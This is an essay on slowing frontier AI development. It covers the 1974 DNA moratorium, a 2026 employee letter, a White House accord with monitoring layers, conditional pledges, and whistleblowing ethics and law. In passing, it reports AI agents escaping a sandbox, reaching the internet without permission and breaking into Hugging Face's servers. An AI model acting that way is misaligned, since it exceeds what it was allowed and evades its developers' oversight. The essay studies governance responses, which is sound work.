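A pledge can be hard to check. DeepMind signed the 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and its owner, Google, has since agreed to let the Pentagon use its models. Whether that breaks the pledge depends on what the Pentagon does with the models and on whether supplying a general model counts as support. The protein scientists promised to buy DNA only from suppliers that compare orders with the sequences of known pathogens. That promise is easier to check, because a laboratory's invoices show which suppliers it used.

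### Why the 1974 halt held

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter announcing that they would put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new toxins, or that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked everyone else to hold off too until an international meeting could assess the danger.

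That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. After several days of argument, the participants agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions where the estimated risk was higher. These ranged from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms, and included using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. Berg later wrote that scientists everywhere had observed the halt, although many of them disliked it.

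Few laboratories could do these experiments in 1974, and several leaders of the field had signed the letter. One of them, Stanley Cohen, supplied other groups with a ring of bacterial DNA needed for the work and asked them to promise not to use it for certain hazardous experiments. The letter was also specific enough for a biologist to know whether it covered a planned experiment.

Funders could enforce the restraint as well. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, turned the Asilomar recommendations into conditions for its grants in 1976. When Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without the required approval, he lost some of his NIH funding. Academic biologists also had little to gain from cheating in secret, because they would have had to publish the results to get credit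 for them.

The halt lasted about seven months and cost little, since there was not yet a biotechnology industry that could lose money. The danger turned out to be much smaller than Berg's group had feared. The NIH soon began to relax its rules, and James Watson, who had signed the letter, later regretted it.

The AI pause letter of 2023 had some of the same advantages, since few companies could train a model more powerful than GPT-4 and each would have known whether it was doing so. But the people running those companies had not agreed to stop, and their investors wanted them to go faster. A company can also profit from a model without publishing its methods.

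### *Pacing the Frontier*

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, came from employees of frontier AI companies, who could slow AI down themselves. They wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and saw "a real risk" that AI would then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those "technical and governance tools".

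The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a syndicated CNN story, does not make this distinction. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a policy group, as saying that the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause".

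The signers also did not use the word "extinction", although one of them, Neel Nanda, has put the probability of extinction at 10% or more. They did not specify what the tools would be, what evidence should trigger a slowdown or who would decide on one, and they made no promises about their own work.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence would kill everyone, called the statement progress but accused its signers of understating the danger. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* goes through his criticisms one by one. Soares objected to the signers' opening claim that a better future "is not guaranteed", which he thought was a strange way to describe a disagreement between experts who put the chance of destroying civilisation at 2–20% and those who put it above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge,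 he argued, the authorities would close it immediately. He also thought that security measures and oversight would be useless against a superintelligence that improves itself, and that the signers should have asked for the option to stop before automated research got out of control.

thezvi agreed that the opening was too weak and preferred Soares's wording on stopping, but thought it would have cost the letter many signatures. He defended security measures as necessary even if they are not enough. The vagueness, in his view, was deliberate, because it let people sign whether they feared extinction or merely more incidents like the one at Hugging Face. That is a good reason for drafting the letter as its organisers did. It also means that nobody can tell from a signature how worried the signer is or what they would be willing to give up.

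The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The organisers had therefore collected most of the names before publication, so nobody had to be the first to sign in public.

Andrew Trask, who works on privacy in AI, estimated what share of each company had signed, and thezvi reproduces his figures:

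| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These percentages are rough because Trask counted signers by searching the letter's website for company names, and LinkedIn headcounts include sales staff, lawyers and people with out-of-date profiles. The share of researchers who signed is probably higher, and thezvi notes that well-known people signed at a much higher rate than the rest.

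The differences between companies may reflect their leaders' attitudes as much as their employees' beliefs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, so an Anthropic engineer risked little by signing. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed. But on the same day Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", so a junior engineer at Meta might have hesitated. Hardly anyone from xAI seems to have signed.

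Company support makes the letter more persuasive in Washington but less of a protest. A reader commenting on thezvi's post argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on the employees' own managers, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in 2023. He thought this one was aimed at a government that does not want to hand decisions to international bodies. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that policymakers know they lack expertise and that credible public signals help them justify acting.

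The Next Web quotes a blunter objection from Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive: "It is their company. They could just stop." This applies far more to Amodei than to an infrastructure engineer, who can stop only her own work. Even Amodei can reply that rivals would take the lead if Anthropic stopped alone. But he could have said what Anthropic would do if others agreed to slow down, which would have turned part of his request into a pledge.

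### From July to December 2026

The US and Chinese governments both took steps on AI in the months after the letter, but there is no good evidence that the letter caused them. The US government was already intervening before the letter appeared. Nolan reports that it had suspended two of Anthropic's models for several weeks and delayed the full release of GPT-5.6. The Hugging Face intrusion had also become public a week before the letter.

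American and Chinese officials had held a first dialogue on AI by 24 September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The two governments then announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which differ mainly in their name for the technology. The White House used President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese used "AI". Neither statement includes a plan to slow development.

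On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The two-page document is closer to a pledge than the July letter because the companies undertook to do things themselves. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, it has four layers:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
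2. An internal team that checks the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulation. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Each company can choose its own auditor, because the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. On 3 December the signatories agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim for their board committees to meet by 31 January. These dates are specific enough for outsiders to notice a missed deadline,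 but a weak auditor would be harder to spot.

The accord would have helped the OpenAI staff who saw warning signs before the Hugging Face intrusion, because someone outside the team would have been checking the sandbox. It does little for the signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, who wanted a way to slow every company at once. In November Trump and Xi Jinping reached an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding appears in no written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", which is hard to reconcile with the request for an international effort.

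The companies have done more of what the signers wanted than the government has. On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow down until safety research could catch up. By early December he had published a second essay setting out what AI legislation should contain, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. OpenAI had proposed measuring progress using its base models' perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. Regulators could use such a figure to tell whether a slowdown was working, if they could check it. But the companies were still releasing more capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

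### A pledge that depends on other people

Many signers of *Pacing the Frontier* would like to go slower but see no point in doing it alone. A conditional pledge is meant for people in this position. Each person promises to stop a particular kind of work if a certain share of their peers also stops.

Suppose that a company has 100 researchers who could help AI agents take over the training of the next model. They have different conditions for refusing:

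| Researchers | Condition for refusing |
|---|---|
| 5 | None; they will refuse whatever others do |
| 15 | At least 20 of the 100 refuse, counting themselves |
| 30 | At least 50 refuse, counting themselves |
| 50 | They will not refuse |

If everyone waits to see what the others do, only five people refuse, because five is too few to meet anyone else's condition. Suppose instead that they all give their conditions in confidence to someone they trust, who looks for the largest group whose conditions can all be met at once. The first three rows add up to 50 people, which is enough for everyone in them, so 50 people refuse together. The researchers have the same opinions in both cases, but when they wait for each other, they can't see that enough of them agree.

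The arrangement is fragile. If one of the 30 backs out, only 49 people are left, so the other 29 are released from their promise and the number falls to 20. If one of the 15 then backs out, the number falls to five. People can guard against this by setting their condition slightly below the number they expect to sign. If the 30 had set theirs at 45, five of them could have backed out without releasing the rest.

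A public letter can show people that others share their worries. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Google and OpenAI staff had a similar aim in their February letter on military AI. They accused the government of trying to divide the companies and wrote that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. But a list of names doesn't show under what conditions each signer would stop work. The 546 signers at Anthropic might include 500 people, or only 20, who would refuse to automate AI research if half their colleagues also refused.

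People may also fail to keep a conditional pledge once enough others have signed. In the Free State Project, American libertarians promised to move to New Hampshire if 20,000 people made the same promise. They reached that number in 2016, but only about 6,000 had moved by 2022. Leaving a well-paid job, like moving house, is a lot to ask, so people would probably be more likely to keep a pledge to refuse one specific task than a pledge to resign.

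### Competition law and verification

A conditional pledge is legally safer for employees than for companies. American competition law mostly exempts workers who act together over their own labour, but an agreement between rivals to hold back a product can be illegal even when they have a good reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code of ethics forbade members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court held that nobody can defend an agreement to restrict competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

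There are good reasons to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. AI companies that agreed to delay a model could be protecting the public or their profits, and outsiders might not be able to tell which. A chief executive who announces that he will pause if his rivals do comes close to proposing an illegal agreement.

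Geoff Penington, an OpenAI researcher who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, listed antitrust among the difficulties of coordinating a slowdown. In November the lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) published advice for the companies, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. Antitrust law also helps explain why the July letter was a request. American courts generally protect rivals who petition the government together, and Congress could exempt a safety agreement from antitrust law or impose the same limit on everyone.

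Companies would still need to know that their rivals had slowed down. Inspectors could probably spot a very large training run from its use of chips and electricity. Automated AI research is harder to detect because it could run on the same computers that serve customers. According to thezvi, MIRI's researchers have found that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if the company reports enough detail. An inspector could therefore rerun a sample of a company's declared work and check that the results match, but this would not reveal work on hidden computers.

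Employees who make a pledge within one company avoid much of this difficulty, because they can see whether their colleagues have stopped and don't need a rival's agreement. But their rivals carry on, so the pledge gains no more time than their company's lead. A pledge whose condition covered the leading companies together would gain more time, but the signers would have to trust people in laboratories they can't observe.

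## Deciding whether to warn the public

A researcher who signs an open letter shares the risk of retaliation with hundreds of other people. If she warns the public on her own, she has to choose the words herself, and any anger from her employer falls on her alone.

The researcher may owe the public a warning partly because she knows things they don't, which is the reason Szilard gave in 1945. She has seen unreleased models, failed tests and her managers' reactions to them. She has also helped to create the danger, so she has more responsibility for it than a bystander, just as a workman who digs a hole in the road has to put up a barrier even if a passer-by can perhaps walk on.

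People also can't accept or refuse a risk that nobody has told them about. A surgeon has to explain an operation before the patient agrees to it. AI companies can't get individual consent from everyone, but people can give or withhold a rough kind of consent through their governments if they know what the companies are doing. By this argument, the researcher also has to be fair about the benefits, since a patient who hears only about the dangers of an operation can't make a proper choice either.

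### When a warning becomes a duty

Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act. Richard De George, an American business ethicist, proposed the standard theory of it. He argues that engineers may go public about an unsafe product if they meet three conditions, and must do so only if they meet two more. *DeGeorge's Conditions* reproduces the passage where he makes this argument, and TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* gives a fuller version of all five conditions. The table applies them to a researcher who judges a 10% chance of catastrophe too high but has no document proving danger.

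| De George's condition | Needed for | Does she meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public | Permission | Yes, if a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe counts |
| She has told her immediate superior, who will do nothing effective | Permission | Yes, once she has tried |
| She has exhausted the internal channels, up to the board | Permission | Only if she has gone past her manager |
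| She has evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer | Duty | No |
| She has good reason to believe that going public will probably prevent the harm at reasonable cost | Duty | Doubtful |

So De George would permit her to warn the public once she has tried the internal channels, but would not require it. Even the permission depends on reading "will do" harm loosely, since requiring certainty would rule out nearly every useful warning. Roger Boisjoly, for example, did not know that Challenger would explode.

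She might meet the fourth condition by making a smaller claim. She can't prove that the chance of catastrophe is 10%, but she may be able to prove that her company's safety staff put it that high, or that a sandbox failed and managers carried on. The fifth condition is harder to defend. Under it, she has no duty to speak if nobody is likely to listen, but people may not be listening because insiders like her have kept quiet.

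Michael Davis's *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) argues that the standard theory doesn't fit real whistleblowers. Its test case is Boisjoly's testimony to the presidential commission, which could not save the crew because they were already dead. A defender of De George can reply that the testimony might have prevented the next accident, since the shuttle was going to fly again. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) notes that employers demote, bully and fire whistleblowers, and that some go to prison, which makes it hard to see how a general duty to help others could require so much.

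Davis bases the duty on complicity instead. An employee must reveal what she has learned through her work if she has good reason to believe that her organisation is doing something seriously wrong and that her own work will contribute to it unless she speaks. She doesn't need to expect that speaking will prevent harm.

On Davis's theory, the researcher may have a duty to speak even without a document to support her warning. She still needs good grounds for her 10% estimate, and for thinking it wrong to impose such a risk on people who haven't agreed to it. But speaking may not end her complicity. If she posts a warning and then goes back to pre-training, she contributes as much to the next model as before, so complicity gives her at least as much reason to change jobs as to speak. The theory works better for a safety researcher whose company cites her tests to reassure the public, because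 her silence then helps to mislead people.

### Tarasoff and the identifiable victim

Courts have had to decide when therapists must warn people about dangerous patients. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They released him because he seemed rational, and Moore's superior ordered staff to take no further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and in October Poddar killed her.

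In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that Tatiana Tarasoff's parents could sue the therapists of the man who killed her for failing to warn of the danger. Under American common law, people generally have no duty to warn a stranger about what someone else may do. The court made an exception because therapists have a special relationship with their patients. Therapists who conclude, or should have concluded, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

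Psychiatrists' organisations had objected that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The court answered that the risk of unnecessary warnings was "a reasonable price to pay for the lives of possible victims". This supports a researcher who can't prove her 10% estimate, although a discreet warning to one person does much less damage than a public alarm. Moore also argued that he had to obey his superior. The court left that question open, so the ruling doesn't help engineers whose managers have overruled them.

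Four years later the same court limited the duty in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). A county had released a teenager who had said he would kill a young child in his neighbourhood, without saying which one. Within 24 hours he killed a boy who lived a few doors from the teenager's mother. The court held that the county had no duty to warn anyone, because the boy was not an identifiable victim. The majority reasoned that parents already tell their children to beware of strangers, and that warnings about every such release would be so numerous that they would protect hardly anyone.

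Justice Tobriner, who had written the Tarasoff ruling, dissented. He pointed out that a doctor must warn a patient whose medicine makes driving dangerous, even though the doctor can't know which pedestrian the patient might hit. He thought the county should at least have warned the teenager's mother, who could have watched him.

An AI catastrophe would threaten everybody, so on the majority's reasoning a researcher has no legal duty to warn the public about it. Individuals couldn't protect themselves against it either. Tobriner's argument suggests that the researcher should warn someone able to control the danger, such as a regulator. Sometimes the researcher can also warn an identifiable victim. Anyone at OpenAI who had known in July that the company's agents were inside Hugging Face's servers could have told Hugging Face, which could have acted at once. No court seems to have applied Tarasoff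 to a case like this, but the moral argument readily applies.

The court's first opinion in the case, which it replaced in 1976, would fit the situation of AI developers better. In that opinion, available on FindLaw as *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, the judges relied partly on cases holding that people who helped create a danger must warn those it threatens, even if they were not negligent, just as a workman must put up a barrier.

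### The dispute over vague warnings

When the "Right to Warn" letter appeared in June 2024, critics said its signers had little to report. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) found only one specific complaint from Daniel Kokotajlo, an organiser of the letter who had left OpenAI. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this, though it later conceded that it had run an early test in India without the approval of the safety board it shared with OpenAI. The signers argued that secrecy agreements, the subject of their letter, stopped them from saying more.

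Critics made the same objection to Jacob Coxon's statement in September 2026. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had identified no project to shut down, shared no emails and proposed no legislation. She expected the statement to cause more anxiety than change. She still saw some value in it, because colleagues may find it easier to speak up if they don't have to prove everything first.

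Some of this criticism misses what Coxon claimed. Hubinger and Marks confirmed his account of what AI developers believe. But he also wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, and he gave outsiders no way to check that claim.

Axios called the insiders' warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but thought it reckless to dismiss people who had seen unreleased models. Its reporters had talked to dozens of employees over several months and found them increasingly frightened. Their agreement does not show that the fear is justified, because colleagues who share the same information and worries can make the same mistake.

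Other critics suspect that the warnings are marketing, and argue that the companies exaggerate their products' power to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours established firms. The suspicion is more reasonable when the warning comes from an executive with a large shareholding than when it comes from a researcher who has given up his shares, as Forlini notes Coxon did.

False alarms also reduce trust. The judges in Thompson quoted an example in which one person in a thousand will kill, and a test identifies who will with 95% accuracy. Among 100,000 people, the test would catch 95 of the 100 killers and wrongly flag 4,995 others, or about 53 for every killer caught. Warnings about rare disasters have the same problem, even when the people giving them are careful. Sceptics still bring up the case of GPT-2, a language model whose full version OpenAI held back in 2019 for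 fear of misuse, then released nine months later after finding no strong evidence of any.

A researcher accused of being vague can give details, but some details are dangerous to publish. An exact account of how agents got out of a sandbox could help someone else exploit the same flaw before anyone has fixed it.

### Too many people speaking, or nobody

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when several well-meaning people can each take a step that affects everyone, and all rely on their own judgement, someone will take it more often than is best. This happens because the person who most overestimates the step's value can act alone.

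Suppose 20 insiders know about a flaw in a model's safeguards, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each has an independent 5% chance of misjudging this and going public. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 64%. With 100 insiders it is over 99%. If the insiders tend to make the same mistake, perhaps because they have all read the same misleading memo, the chance is lower, and it falls to 5% if either all or none of them would make it.

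Bostrom and his co-authors recommend more conformity to the group. One simple rule would be that nobody publishes until three of the 20 have separately concluded that they should. This cuts the chance of a mistaken publication from 64% to about 8%, but it also suppresses good warnings. Suppose publishing would be right, and each insider has a 10% chance of seeing this and being willing to act. The rule would then cut the chance of publication from 88% to 32%.

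*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes that Bostrom's team admit the historical record does not support their principle. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse does not apply to everyone who acts alone. An insider who knows about it can correct for it by asking why her colleagues have kept quiet. She should hesitate if they have looked at the evidence and think she is wrong, but if they are afraid for their jobs, their silence is no evidence about the danger.

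The opposite failure is that everyone waits for someone else to act. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear.

Game theorists call this situation the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose all 20 insiders want someone to reveal a fact that the public should know, but whoever speaks would suffer a loss equal to 30% of what she gains from the fact being public. She is better off speaking only if there is more than a 30% chance that nobody else will. If they all reason this way, each has about a 6% chance of speaking, and there is a 28% chance that nobody does. If only two people knew, the chance that nobody speaks would be 9%.

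A researcher should worry about speaking too soon if publishing would mainly endanger other people, as with a flaw that attackers could use, and she should wait until colleagues agree with her. If publishing would mainly endanger her own career, as with evidence that managers ignored an alarm, she should worry more about staying silent, because everyone else may be waiting too.

### What to do, and in what order

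The researcher should start with a written warning like Boisjoly's memo. She should check which documents support it and what else might explain what she saw, and then ask a colleague who disagrees with her to look for flaws in it. A specific request such as "Let outsiders test the sandbox" is easier to act on than "slow down".

She should then go to her manager, to a channel that bypasses her manager, and to the board, and set a date by which she expects an answer. If nobody acts, she should go next to a regulator, a legislator or an outside assessor who can examine confidential evidence, and after that to the press. Whistleblower laws may protect her if she reports to a regulator but not if she posts on social media, and a secrecy agreement may bind her, so she needs to consult a lawyer before she contacts anyone outside.

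In TU Delft's version of the third condition, she needs to use only as many internal procedures as are reasonable given the danger and her own safety. If her company's agents are attacking a hospital tonight, she should phone the hospital. She also doesn't need to go through all these steps to state a general opinion about AI risk that reveals nothing confidential, though her employer may have rules about public statements.

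When a researcher gives a probability, she should say whose estimate it is, what outcome it covers and by what date. She might write, "I think there is about a 10% chance that AI kills most people by 2036. This is my judgement. Nobody can measure it, and many experts put it far lower." She should also explain what led her to that number and what would lower it. She should keep the estimate apart from what she has witnessed, so that readers who reject the 10% can still take the evidence seriously. If she owns shares in the company, she should disclose that.

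A researcher who warns the public should withhold methods for weakening a model's refusals, unfixed security flaws, customers' data and the names of junior colleagues. Security researchers usually report a flaw privately to the company that can fix it and publish later. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives the company 90 days before publishing.

*A justification of whistleblowing* proposes that a disclosure should be informative, truthful and supported by evidence, and argues that good intentions are not enough. A researcher who leaves out dangerous details makes her warning less informative and harder to check. She can reduce this problem by showing the full evidence to an independent expert, who can then publicly confirm that it supports her warning.

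## Legal protection and contracts for those who speak out

Most whistleblower statutes protect people who report illegal acts, but training a dangerous AI model is generally legal. The United States has no single whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has instead protected particular groups, such as airline and nuclear workers and people who report securities fraud, and an engineer who fears losing control of a model doesn't belong to any of these groups. One federal law protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but it covers only government employees, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026), an opinion article.

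### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI also asked departing staff to sign a contract promising never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. This kind of contract, called a non-disparagement agreement, goes further than a confidentiality agreement because it bars even criticism based on public facts. People who signed also could not reveal that the agreement existed, so outsiders could not tell whether former employees who didn't criticise the company were satisfied with it or bound by an agreement.

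Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, with no assurance that he would keep his vested equity, worth nearly $2 million. In May the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreements in Vox. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause allowing it to do so should never have existed and that he had not known about it. Piper then found his signature on company documents that allowed such clawbacks. Within days OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity and released most former staff from their non-disparagement agreements.

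Even if OpenAI never carried out the threat, as it says, the threat could still silence people. Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get approval before disclosing information to federal authorities and to give up any whistleblower reward. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements.

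### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They argued that, without effective government oversight, staff were among the few people who could hold AI companies accountable. But they said confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies themselves. The four signers who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, and Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name.

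They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. Companies will not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, or punish critics by interfering with their vested equity.
2. Companies will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Companies will let staff raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
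4. Companies will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept, but the signers agreed that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first.

### One engineer, several laws

Suppose a pre-training engineer who is not on a safety team thinks her company's next training run is dangerous but, as far as she knows, legal. If she reports it, her legal protection depends mostly on where she works.

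| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Court orders, damages, legal fees |
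| California's general law | All employees | A breach of any law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Court orders, damages, fines of up to $10,000 |
| New York's general law | Employees and contractors, current and former | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Managers, public bodies | Reinstatement, back pay, sometimes punitive damages |
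| Illinois's general law | Employees | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Managers, government agencies | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and others | Breaches of the AI Act and other EU laws | The employer, authorities, sometimes the public | Set by each country |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Employees and contractors, current and former | A breach of federal law, a security weakness, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Managers, regulators, Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

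### California

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It imposes heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. At that time, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed the first threshold, and only OpenAI had passed both, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The law probably covers other companies now because of newer models.

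The engineer's first problem is that she may not be a "covered employee". The definition on FindLaw includes only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. LawAI thinks this might cover anyone who works on information security or only members of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide. A pre-training engineer could argue that her choices affect whether a model escapes, but she would be taking a risk. Companies often hire contractors to test models for dangerous abilities, but this section doesn't protect them because the California Legislature removed them from the bill.

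If a court did count her as covered, she would still have to show reasonable cause to believe that the danger came from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
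- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Extinction through loss of control easily meets the threshold for deaths. But the engineer would find it harder to show that the danger is "specific" if she fears what AI may become over several years rather than what this training run is likely to produce.

Smaller dangers can fail the test. Suppose a member of OpenAI's safety staff had told the Attorney General in June 2026 that agents were using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. To rely on the catastrophic-risk rule, she would have needed reasonable cause to think this could lead to harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The break-in at Hugging Face the following month caused no physical injuries.

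An engineer who isn't covered may still be protected if she reports a breach of the law. California's general whistleblower law protects every employee who reports conduct by their employer that they reasonably believe is illegal, and SB 53 gives AI companies new legal duties. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and make no materially false or misleading statements about that risk. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If her company's plan promises a test before each large run and the company skips one, she has much stronger protection if she reports the skipped test to the Attorney General than if she reports only her fear of a catastrophe.

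SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report. It must also share reports and responses with its directors and officers every quarter, except for allegations against themselves. This partly meets the second principle in the "Right to Warn" letter. LawAI warns that companies could often work out who sent an anonymous report, especially if few staff have access to the channel, and that SB 53 does not explicitly stop them from trying. Employees can use the channel if they act in good faith, but to sue over retaliation they must have had reasonable cause for their belief. Someone who reports a sincere but poorly supported worry could therefore lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company retaliates.

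SB 53's strongest feature is its rule on proof. According to the text on FindLaw, once an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such cases. SB 53 probably would not have helped her, since her concerns were not about catastrophic risk, but a similar rule covering her concerns would have required OpenAI to produce strong evidence for its explanation.

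A court can also order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees. But the state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53, so any serious deterrent has to come from the whistleblower's own lawsuit.

Even a legally protected report may not reach anyone who can stop the training run. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

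### New York and Illinois

The engineer would be better off in New York. Since 2022 the state's general whistleblower law has protected employees, former employees and contractors who reasonably believe that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the activity is legal. She would not need to work in safety, and the danger would not need to meet a threshold of 50 casualties. The law also protects people who refuse to take part in the activity rather than report it. She would normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for emergencies.

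New York's frontier model law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It lacks a whistleblower section like California's, but staff will be able to report breaches of its safety and reporting duties as illegal conduct under general whistleblower law.

Illinois also has a law on frontier models, SB 315. Since 2025, the state's general Whistleblower Act has protected good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so an engineer doesn't have to depend on SB 315.

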